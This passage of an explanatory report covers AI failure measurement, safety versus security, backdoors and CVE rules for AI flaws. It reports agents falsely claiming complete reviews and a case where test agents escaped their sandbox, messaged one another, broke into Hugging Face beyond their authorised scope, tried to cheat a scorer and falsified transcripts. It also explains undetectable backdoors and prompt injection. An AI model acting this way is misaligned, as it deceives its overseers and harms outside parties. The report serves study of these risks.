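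These rates matter for training because thousands of chips work together for weeks and pass results between them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six unplanned interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's count includes only corruption that interrupted the job.

To find less visible cases, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built a checker that runs during training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It uses the fact that some calculations have two routes to the same answer. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

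(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

so a mismatch suggests that the chip multiplied A and B wrongly. Rounding can also cause small mismatches, so the checker repeats suspicious calculations when the chip would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents and slowed training by 0.86%. That is roughly one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), which is close to Google's estimate. Most of the incidents had escaped the training software's own alarms.

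Such faults are hard to reproduce. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times, and only one run went wrong. Testing chips before use isn't enough to catch these faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only 25% of the cases had appeared before deployment, and another 40% appeared around a year later, as the circuits aged. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before suspecting the hardware.

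Silent corruption is a glitch by the repair test, because replacing the chip restores correct results. In a deployed product it may still look like an ordinary error, since users can't tell from a wrong answer that the hardware caused it. Meta warns that one faulty machine can affect thousands of users.

### Agents that report unfinished work as done

When an agent works alone for an hour, its final report may be all that the user reads. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate these reports are. They gave agents sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. Each set was short enough for the models to take in at once. A file counted as "touched" if the agent or one of its helpers had seen at least one line unique to it.

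In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report: the agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The false claims contradicted the agents' own records of what they had opened.

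Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 77%, but their users knew that somebody still had to read the remaining files, so the failure was not silent.

Telling agents to delegate to helpers improved coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look successful. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and later trained models on impossible tasks, rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. If this explanation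 is right, the false reports are ordinary errors, since the agents are behaving as trained.

The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. Rates can also vary widely between tests. Claude Fable 5 misled in 40 of 100 runs in Smyth and colleagues' test, but Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic's own evaluation found dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

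Advani's results suggest that an independent check greatly reduces the share of failures that are false successes. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, or about one conversation in ten overall. They made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani doesn't attribute the whole drop to the check.

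False reports are common in real use too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. This share grew over time, even as the episodes became less frequent overall. The data include only episodes in which the developer objected, so they omit false reports that the developer believed.

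### Estimating what nobody noticed

Suppose a company's AI product generates 100,000 outputs a day and 1% of them are wrong. Reviewers check a random 5% of the outputs and catch 70% of the errors in that sample. Of the 1,000 errors each day, about 50 are in the sample. Reviewers catch about 35, so about 965 errors a day go undetected.

If the company records only the errors its reviewers catch, its log shows 35 incidents in 100,000 outputs, or an error rate of 0.035%. The true rate is almost 29 times higher. Changes in the count can also mislead. If the company checks twice as many outputs, the count rises to 70, which makes the product seem worse. The product can also look better because its errors have become more convincing. If reviewers catch only 35% of the errors they see, the count falls by half.

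Public incident databases include a failure only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI product and reports it. A spectacular failure, such as Replit's AI agent deleting a user's database, is likely to be recorded, whereas a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks is not. An assessor therefore can't treat a short list of incidents as evidence that a product is safe, or compare two products by their incident counts without knowing how hard each company looked for failures.

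But under-recording doesn't make silent failures impossible to measure. In the example, the company can divide its 35 catches by the share it checked and by the reviewers' catch rate:

35 ÷ (0.05 × 0.70) = 1,000

This works if the sample is random. An estimate from one day's count would usually fall between about 670 and 1,330 by chance, but a month of counts narrows the range considerably. Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. A failure that affects one output in a million would happen every ten days, and these reviewers would catch one about every nine months.

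The company also has to find out that the catch rate is 70%. It can do this with canary inputs, which are test cases with known answers or planted errors. Smyth and colleagues used planted defects, after first confirming that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they had removed it. Meta tests its hardware similarly, running calculations with known answers across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and quicker tests alongside normal work.

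Canaries measure the detection rate only for failures that resemble them. Zheng and colleagues found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appeared only with particular training data. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, cite a detection rate of about 70% for hardware diagnostic suites. An estimate of total errors depends heavily on this rate. If the reviewers in the example caught 40% of errors instead of 70%, their 35 catches would imply 1,750 errors a day rather than 1,000.

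In outcome tracking, the company compares outputs with what happened later, as the sepsis researchers did, or with an independent record such as a refunds database, so it doesn't rely on a reviewer's judgement of the output. This takes longer, and the record may also have gaps. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that neither the model nor the staff recognised would not appear among the model's misses.

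## Telling a deliberate attack from an accident

A company can estimate by sampling how many of its product's outputs were wrong, but not how many of those errors somebody caused on purpose. Two possible explanations for the finance manager's misdirected message are that the email assistant obeyed Northgate's routine notice and that it obeyed the hidden line in the attachment. The model's mistake is the same in both cases, but only the hidden line was an attack.

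### Safety and security

Engineers usually assign accidents to safety and attacks to security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to see whether noise has changed anything. A checksum doesn't stop an intruder, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect the intruder, the sender needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key.

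*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separates inherent risks, such as bias and hallucinations, from adversarial ones, which come from the deliberate actions of motivated and experienced people. It counts security flaws in the underlying platform as inherent risks, though deliberately exploiting one would be adversarial.

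*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, files attacks under "Security and Misuse" and unintentional failures under "Reliability", because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A threat modeller asks who might attack a product, what they want and what they can reach, while a quality engineer samples normal use and counts the failures.

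The opposing case is that somebody has to manage safety and security risks together, or one will be forgotten. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of medical devices. US manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the regulator had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues also found that one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five times in a discussion of AI security. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security, so translation can also make the scope of an agreement unclear.

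The two kinds of failure also cause each other. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a security breach becomes a safety failure when a hijacked car crashes. Conversely, a model that doesn't check its input carefully enough is easier to manipulate. Fixes can also conflict. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and publishing how it works may help attackers as well as users.

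These positions are fairly compatible. Lin and colleagues want clear definitions and also a unified approach to managing risk, and Eticas keeps its two categories in one taxonomy. Analyzing accidents and attacks separately makes sense because the methods differ, but the budget and the final decision should cover both. Some controls also help with both. An authentication code detects noise as well as tampering, and an email assistant that asks for confirmation before writing to a new outside address would catch some honest mistakes and some attacks.

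### Average losses and worst cases

The methods differ because the mathematics does. Let p(x) be the share of ordinary queries that consist of the input x, and let L(x) be the loss when the system receives it. The accident risk per query is the average loss:

accident risk = Σ p(x) × L(x)

An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If A is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach, the loss from each successful attempt is close to the worst one available:

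attack risk ≈ max L(x), for x in A

If one in a million ordinary queries makes a product fail, and each failure costs $100, ten million queries will cause about ten failures (usually between 4 and 16), costing about $1,000 in total. But an attacker who finds one failing input can submit it 10,000 times and cause $1 million of damage. Qi and colleagues make the same point about a failure that happens by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger every time.

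An attacker who guessed blindly at ten queries a second would need about 28 hours on average to find a failing input, and a skilled attacker would have better methods. If the developer fixed half of the failing inputs, accidents would fall by about half, but the blind attacker would need 56 hours instead of 28 and could then do as much damage as before.

To reduce the risk of attack substantially, a developer has to either remove every input that an attacker could use to make the system fail or limit what an attacker can reach or gain. Nobody knows how to remove all such inputs for a language model. Replit limited what an attacker could reach or gain by separating its databases, although it did so after an accident.

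The maximum overstates the danger if nobody wants to attack the product, or if a monitor blocks the attacker after the third attempt. An insurer pricing cover for a year's attacks would also want to know how likely they are. Qi and colleagues argue that past frequencies are a poor guide to that likelihood because attackers change their methods, whereas the rate of a known kind of accident is fairly stable.

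A filter that a determined person can get past may still prevent many accidents, so an assessor should not judge a safety measure only by whether an attacker can defeat it. The assessor should report separately how well the measure performs against attacks and against accidents.

An average can hide the weakness an attacker would look for. Galdon Clavell and colleagues discuss published results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that had been given email addresses to keep private. It revealed none of them when nothing in the prompt encouraged disclosure. After seeing one example of a model disclosing an address, it did so in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. The average of the three rates is 45%, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour in any of the conditions. Eticas therefore grades a system by its worst result and records separately how widespread the problem is.

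### Two Grok episodes

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change early on 14 May to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a faulty update to code outside the language model, which had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

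Someone who saw only the posts could not have told which episode began with a deliberate change, because in both Grok looked like a chatbot with extreme political views. If xAI's explanations are right, the July episode was a glitch, because engineers could undo the update. The May episode was closer to an insider attack. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt had bypassed xAI's review process. An unauthorised change like this breaches the system's integrity even if the person who made it believed it would improve Grok.

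Outsiders have little evidence for either explanation beyond xAI's own statements. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose who made the May change or how. Grok gave its own account of what its prompt had told it to do, but the article says this account is unreliable, for the same reason the Replit agent's confession was. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

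After the May episode, xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and extra checks on prompt changes, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can examine official edits, but publishing a prompt does not prove that it is the one in use. It also would not have revealed a fault in other code, such as the one xAI blamed in July.

A company may have a financial interest in calling an incident an attack rather than an accident. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law a company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model does, but one that followed best practice might escape liability if users deliberately defeated its safeguards. The law is unsettled, but because of this incentive an assessor should ask to see the records that support the company's description.

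### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Examining the model may not show whether a failure was an attack or an accident. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and can switch on with a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are some backdoors that no practical test can detect.

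"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by making small changes to the application. To do this, it uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a routine to the model that looks for a valid signature in small details of the application, such as the last digits of its numbers. If the routine finds one, the model approves the loan, and otherwise it answers exactly as it would without the routine.

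The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes. To find one that the honest and backdoored models treat differently, it would have to forge a signature, so a successful test would also break the signature scheme. In symbols, for every efficient test T,

| Pr[T flags the backdoored model] − Pr[T flags the honest model] | ≤ ε

where ε shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. The test does no better than guessing.

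This version assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. An engineer with access to the model's code might notice the signature routine. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that draws a large set of random numbers and then fits a simple formula to them. The dishonest company draws the numbers from a subtly skewed distribution. Distinguishing them from numbers drawn correctly would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

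The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from full inspection covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and a type of neural network. It doesn't cover large language models, but that is no reason to think they are easier to inspect. The proof applies only to tests of the finished model, so it doesn't rule out discovering a backdoor from the company's emails or by repeating the training with random numbers that the bank has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss adding random noise to each input, which can disable some backdoors without anyone having to find them.

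An assessor therefore can't rule out an attack on the basis of a clean test result. If the bank's model approves an unsuitable loan, the cause may be an ordinary error or a backdoor. Records of who trained the model and how are more likely than test results to show which it was.

### Evidence of intent

Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

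odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if attack ÷ probability of the evidence if accident)

The misdirected message looks the same whether an attack or an accident caused it, so it doesn't change the odds of an attack. Hidden text in an attachment can change them greatly. In an invented example, one misdirected message in 100 is due to an attack, and investigators find hidden text addressed to AI assistants after half of all attacks but only one in 10,000 accidents. The text is therefore 5,000 times as likely to be found after an attack as after an accident, and finding it changes the odds from 99 to 1 against an attack to about 50 to 1 in favour.

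| Evidence | Suggests an attack | Suggests an accident | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input logs | An attachment contains instructions to AI assistants that people can't see. | The assistant misread an ordinary notice to customers. | An intruder may have altered the log. |
| Access and change records | Somebody edited the prompt at night and skipped the review. | Failures began just after an approved update. | An intruder may have used an honest employee's account. |
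| Data provenance | A training file no longer matches the original. | The error was already in a trusted source. | The original may itself be dishonest. |
| Repetition | One account tries many variants of an input, each closer to success. | Failures are scattered among unrelated users. | A faulty template can repeat the same failure exactly. |

Companies have to collect most of this evidence before anything goes wrong. Vassilev recommends recording the web addresses of datasets and models along with their cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. He also recommends inspecting user input and monitoring the running system. A hash can show that somebody replaced a file after the company recorded it, but not whether the original already contained poisoned data.

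If a product fails once in a million queries, five failures in 100 queries from one account are almost certainly not chance. Their common cause could still be an odd character in a customer's template, so the assessor has to find out whether somebody was looking for a way to make the product fail. A series of slightly different inputs is better evidence of this than the same input sent five times.

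Some cases stay unclear even when the records are complete. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area of casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. These users act deliberately but may not want to harm anyone. People filling in a reporting form therefore often have to guess whether there was bad intent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

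In July 2026 the attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out of this environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

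Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police. OpenAI told the company on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and announced this publicly the next day. Before hearing from OpenAI, Hugging Face believed it was under criminal attack, Cameron writes in *The five-day gap*. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company suspected an AI agent, but it could not tell whose agent it was or what it was for. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the intruder's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. Hugging Face could see the intruder's actions but could not determine the intent from them.

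OpenAI did not know either, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings of the company's own investigation. There had been warnings, though. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity on the internal network to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop it. After a related compromise of an internal service, the company paused several evaluations, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. In its report, OpenAI calls the agents' later actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation.

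The best evidence about the agents' aims comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

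The agents' instructions allowed them to attack one assigned target through one specified vulnerability. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited this way, so many agents had an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI models examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked, and 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' records. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a correct answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, and a simpler cheat the agents had already found would have worked.

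The transcripts rule out one kind of accident, because Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had stolen. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

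The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, and some gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, even when agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, they did so to fool the scorer.

This evidence has unusual weaknesses, because the agents under investigation could alter the logs. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had successfully falsified. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they can't exclude subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of this model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed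 that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The findings on scope are the most reliable, since they rest partly on direct quotations, while the apparent rarity of attempts to deceive people is less certain.

For Hugging Face, this was an attack under the definition used here, because agents made a sustained, deliberate attempt to get past its access controls. The attempt was deliberate whether or not a model has intentions in the human sense, because the agents planned their steps towards unauthorised access and continued after writing that it was unauthorised. The case is harder to classify under the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, which also requires malice. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and harm to Hugging Face seems to have been a side effect.

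For OpenAI, the incident was an accident, in that nobody at the company wanted it to happen. But it followed from a containment failure and from deliberate decisions to disable safeguards and restart the evaluations. Qi and colleagues' framework allows both descriptions, because it also distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed an outsider, and a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system failed to keep an intruder out.

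Wijk and colleagues use a third label, "misalignment incident", for cases in which a model pursues something its developers didn't want. The label is useful because these cases need a different remedy, since there is no criminal to arrest and repairing the software that let the agents out does not change what they will try next time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate what "motives" drove the worst of them, and how training and deployment produced those motives. Such cases have also occurred outside OpenAI. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

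The label should accompany "attack", not replace it. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, rebuild machines and replace credentials whatever the agents' motives were, and it had to start before anybody could have read a transcript. The risk also had to be calculated as it would be for an attack, because hundreds of agents were searching for a way in, even though no human adversary took part. The average loss over ordinary traffic would have been almost useless as a measure of the danger. An assessor should use the worst case whenever a person or a program is searching for failures, including when the program is the company's own model.

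The law still focuses on a person's intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It suggests that negligence may fit better, because OpenAI chose to run capable models without some of their safeguards in an environment that failed to contain them. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that the same acts would probably have been prohibited if a human had carried them out. It identifies a possible gap in legislation from 1990 and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

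## When a flaw in an AI system counts as a vulnerability

An assessor may never learn whether somebody meant to send the finance manager's figures to Northgate, but can often still decide whether the email assistant has a vulnerability. If the assistant treats text in attachments as instructions, it will follow both a routine notice and a hidden line of text, and it had this weakness before either arrived.

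The main public list of vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a programme that gives each disclosed software vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2024-3303. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US National Vulnerability Database requires a CVE identifier for every entry. When federal rules tell agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in this database. Commercial scanners also tend to look for CVE identifiers. A weakness without an identifier can be just as dangerous, but fewer people are obliged to act on it.

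### What the CVE rules require

The programme leaves most decisions to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of which are companies that assign identifiers for their own products. The current version (4.2.0) of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026 and defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first is one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". This second part matches the definition used by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

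The two parts of the definition can lead to different answers. Suppose an overnight update shifts the assistant's address column and the figures go to Northgate. Nobody has exploited anything, but the assistant has broken the firm's policy on unpublished figures. The faulty update fits the second part but arguably not the first. The rules don't specify which part prevails and leave the decision to the CNA's judgement. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier anyway.

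Three clauses matter most for AI:

- Conditions or behaviours with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities (4.1.2). Examples of an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, or another violation of security policy.
- The ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or blocking attacks should not count either (4.1.6). There are exceptions if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or if its implementation has a specific vulnerability.
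- To decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or several, CNAs should consider whether engineers could fix them independently (4.1.9).

In these rules, "should not" means "not recommended", so a CNA can depart from the first two clauses. A stricter clause forbids CNAs to decide based on the type of technology alone, and it names artificial intelligence as an example. A CNA therefore cannot refuse an identifier solely because the flaw is in an AI model's behavior.

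### Jailbreaks, hallucinations and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that the model treats as an instruction. The hidden line in Northgate's attachment is a prompt injection. The three clauses treat jailbreaks and prompt injections quite differently from hallucinations.

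| Problem | Is there a security impact? | Does it only get past an imperfect defence? | Can engineers fix it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Usually not, if the user gains only some text. | Usually yes, which counts against an identifier. | Rarely, since many wordings exploit the same gap in training. |
| Hallucination | Not unless something relies on the answer for security. | No, because there is no defence to get past. | Rarely, since developers can't retrain a model for each false statement. |
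| Prompt injection | Yes, if a stranger's text can make the product disclose data or take an action. | Only if the report is just about a filter that missed the text. | Often, by changing how one product handles the text or what it may do. |

If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree, so a developer that treats its refusal rules as a security policy could probably assign a CVE identifier to a jailbreak. The exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques is harder to apply. If determined users always get past a model's refusals, its training could be considered either imperfect or fundamentally ineffective, and the rules set no threshold between the two. A filter that never examines attachments over a certain size is an easier case, because an engineer can point to the mistake in the code.

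The case for treating a prompt injection flaw as a vulnerability depends a lot on what the researcher reports. Suppose the email assistant has a detector for malicious text, and a researcher finds a phrasing that it misses. A report about the detector alone is weak, because detectors like this always miss something. The report is much stronger if it shows that a stranger's attachment can make the assistant email files to an outside address without approval. It also suggests adding an approval step, which would work even when the detector fails.

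The clause on independent fixes only helps a CNA decide how many identifiers to assign. It doesn't require a vulnerability to be fixable. Under another clause, CNAs should assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available", so a product isn't excluded from the list just because nobody knows how to stop its model from following instructions in hidden text.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

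The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also has a team that attacks AI systems to test them, thinks CVE identifiers should almost never name a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* reasons roughly as follows:

1. A CVE identifies a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model is a static file of numbers. Under attack it still does what it was built to do, which is to turn inputs into outputs.
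3. The attacker succeeds because the software around the model gives too much access, fails to monitor queries or doesn't filter outputs.
4. Every model is open to the same families of attack, so an identifier for one model would only repeat what everyone knows.
5. CVEs exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, and the fixes belong in applications and in frameworks (the software that loads and runs models).

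NVIDIA compares the model to a database. In a blind SQL injection, an attacker sends crafted queries through a poorly written application and extracts secret data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, so the vulnerability is in the application. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to attacks in which people copy a model by querying it, recover private training data from it, or alter a stop sign so that the model reads it as a speed limit sign. Some "model attacks" are even more clearly attacks on ordinary software. For example, a model file in an unsafe format can run malicious code when a program loads it. Converting the file to a safe format removes that risk.

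NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model in which an attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Users can then identify the file of compromised weights and stop using it, although NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks are often a better remedy. The CVE rules are compatible with this exception, since they let CNAs treat a product as a vulnerability if an attacker has modified it to make it malicious.

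But the exception weakens the claim that an attacked model is only doing what it was built to do. A backdoored model also turns inputs into outputs according to its weights. If that is all "built to do" means, no model can fail, not even a poisoned one. If it means producing the outputs the developer intended, a model that follows instructions in hidden text has failed too. The poisoned model differs in that its defect is specific to one file, so NVIDIA's argument depends mainly on its fourth and fifth steps.

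These steps work better as practical advice than as a reading of the rules, which allow identifiers for weaknesses that many products share and for weaknesses that nobody can fix. Still, a hospital or bank would often be unable to act on an identifier attached to a model, whereas it could act on an instruction such as "upgrade this application to version 0.8.5".

The database comparison also makes the application developer's job sound easier than it is. SQL has a reliable way to pass a user's text to the database as data, so the database never runs it as a command, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate data from instructions. Developers can limit what a manipulated model can do, and they are probably the right people to ask for a fix, but they can't provide a complete one on their own.

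Two older identifiers show how the division works in practice. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) discusses CVE-2019-20634, which concerned an email-security product from Proofpoint. The product exposed its classification scores, and an attacker who collected enough of them could build a copy of the model to practise on. The mitigation was to disclose less information, as NVIDIA would recommend. The second identifier, CVE-2019-8760, concerned Apple's Face ID. Spring and colleagues quote Apple's description of the fix as "improving Face ID machine learning models". The identifier named a product, but Apple made the repair in the model. NVIDIA may be right about where to record most vulnerabilities, but engineers may still have to fix some of them in the model.

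### What if model flaws had CVE numbers?

Spring and colleagues, who worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, explored the opposite policy in two thought experiments. The first concerned a notice CERT/CC had published about gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a model's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. Attackers can construct inputs that make classifiers trained this way give almost any wrong answer. The notice had a CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier, and Spring and colleagues asked whether it should have one.

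The analysis applied version 3.0 of the CVE rules, then in force, to gradient descent. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no supplier to ask. A product with a stated tolerance for false alarms or misses could be said to have a security policy, which an attacker would violate by supplying inputs that are normally rare. When a weakness lies in a shared design, the rules give a separate identifier to each product that uses the design insecurely, unless there is no secure way to use it, in which case the design gets a single identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules pointed to one identifier for the whole technique. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, was a precedent.

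Some analysts at CERT/CC disagreed with the result of applying the rules. They preferred to list the problem in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion catalogue of *types* of mistake. For example, "buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, while a buffer overflow in a particular version of a browser gets a CVE identifier. The analysts objected that an algorithm has no owner to repair it, and that attackers can't reach every model trained with it. Many organisations' policies also require them to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but no fix existed for this problem. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

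Spring and colleagues also had trouble scoring the problem's severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System scores the reasonable worst case on a scale from 0 to 10. An algorithm can be part of almost anything, including a car's autopilot, so they took a crash as the worst case and got a score of 10.0. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

The second experiment gave identifiers to individual trained models. Researchers had printed a T-shirt with a pattern that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors, and Spring and colleagues named the imaginary identifier for this case "CVE-tee". It would be more useful than an identifier for gradient descent, because defenders could respond to it. A site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a printed shirt. But all trained models were open to attackers who knew their defences,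 so every AI product would ship with at least one open CVE. Researchers might also stop sharing models if a CVE seemed to discredit their work.

The 2026 rules keep the provision on shared designs almost unchanged, and it affects how many identifiers prompt injection should get. If no product can safely let a language model read untrusted text, one identifier should cover them all; otherwise, each unsafe product needs its own. A product whose model can read a stranger's email but can't send anything or reveal private data is arguably safe enough, which favours separate identifiers.

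### Weaknesses that engineers can only partly patch

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the weakness harder to exploit or less harmful. Much of the disagreement over AI vulnerabilities arises because many have mitigations but no fix.

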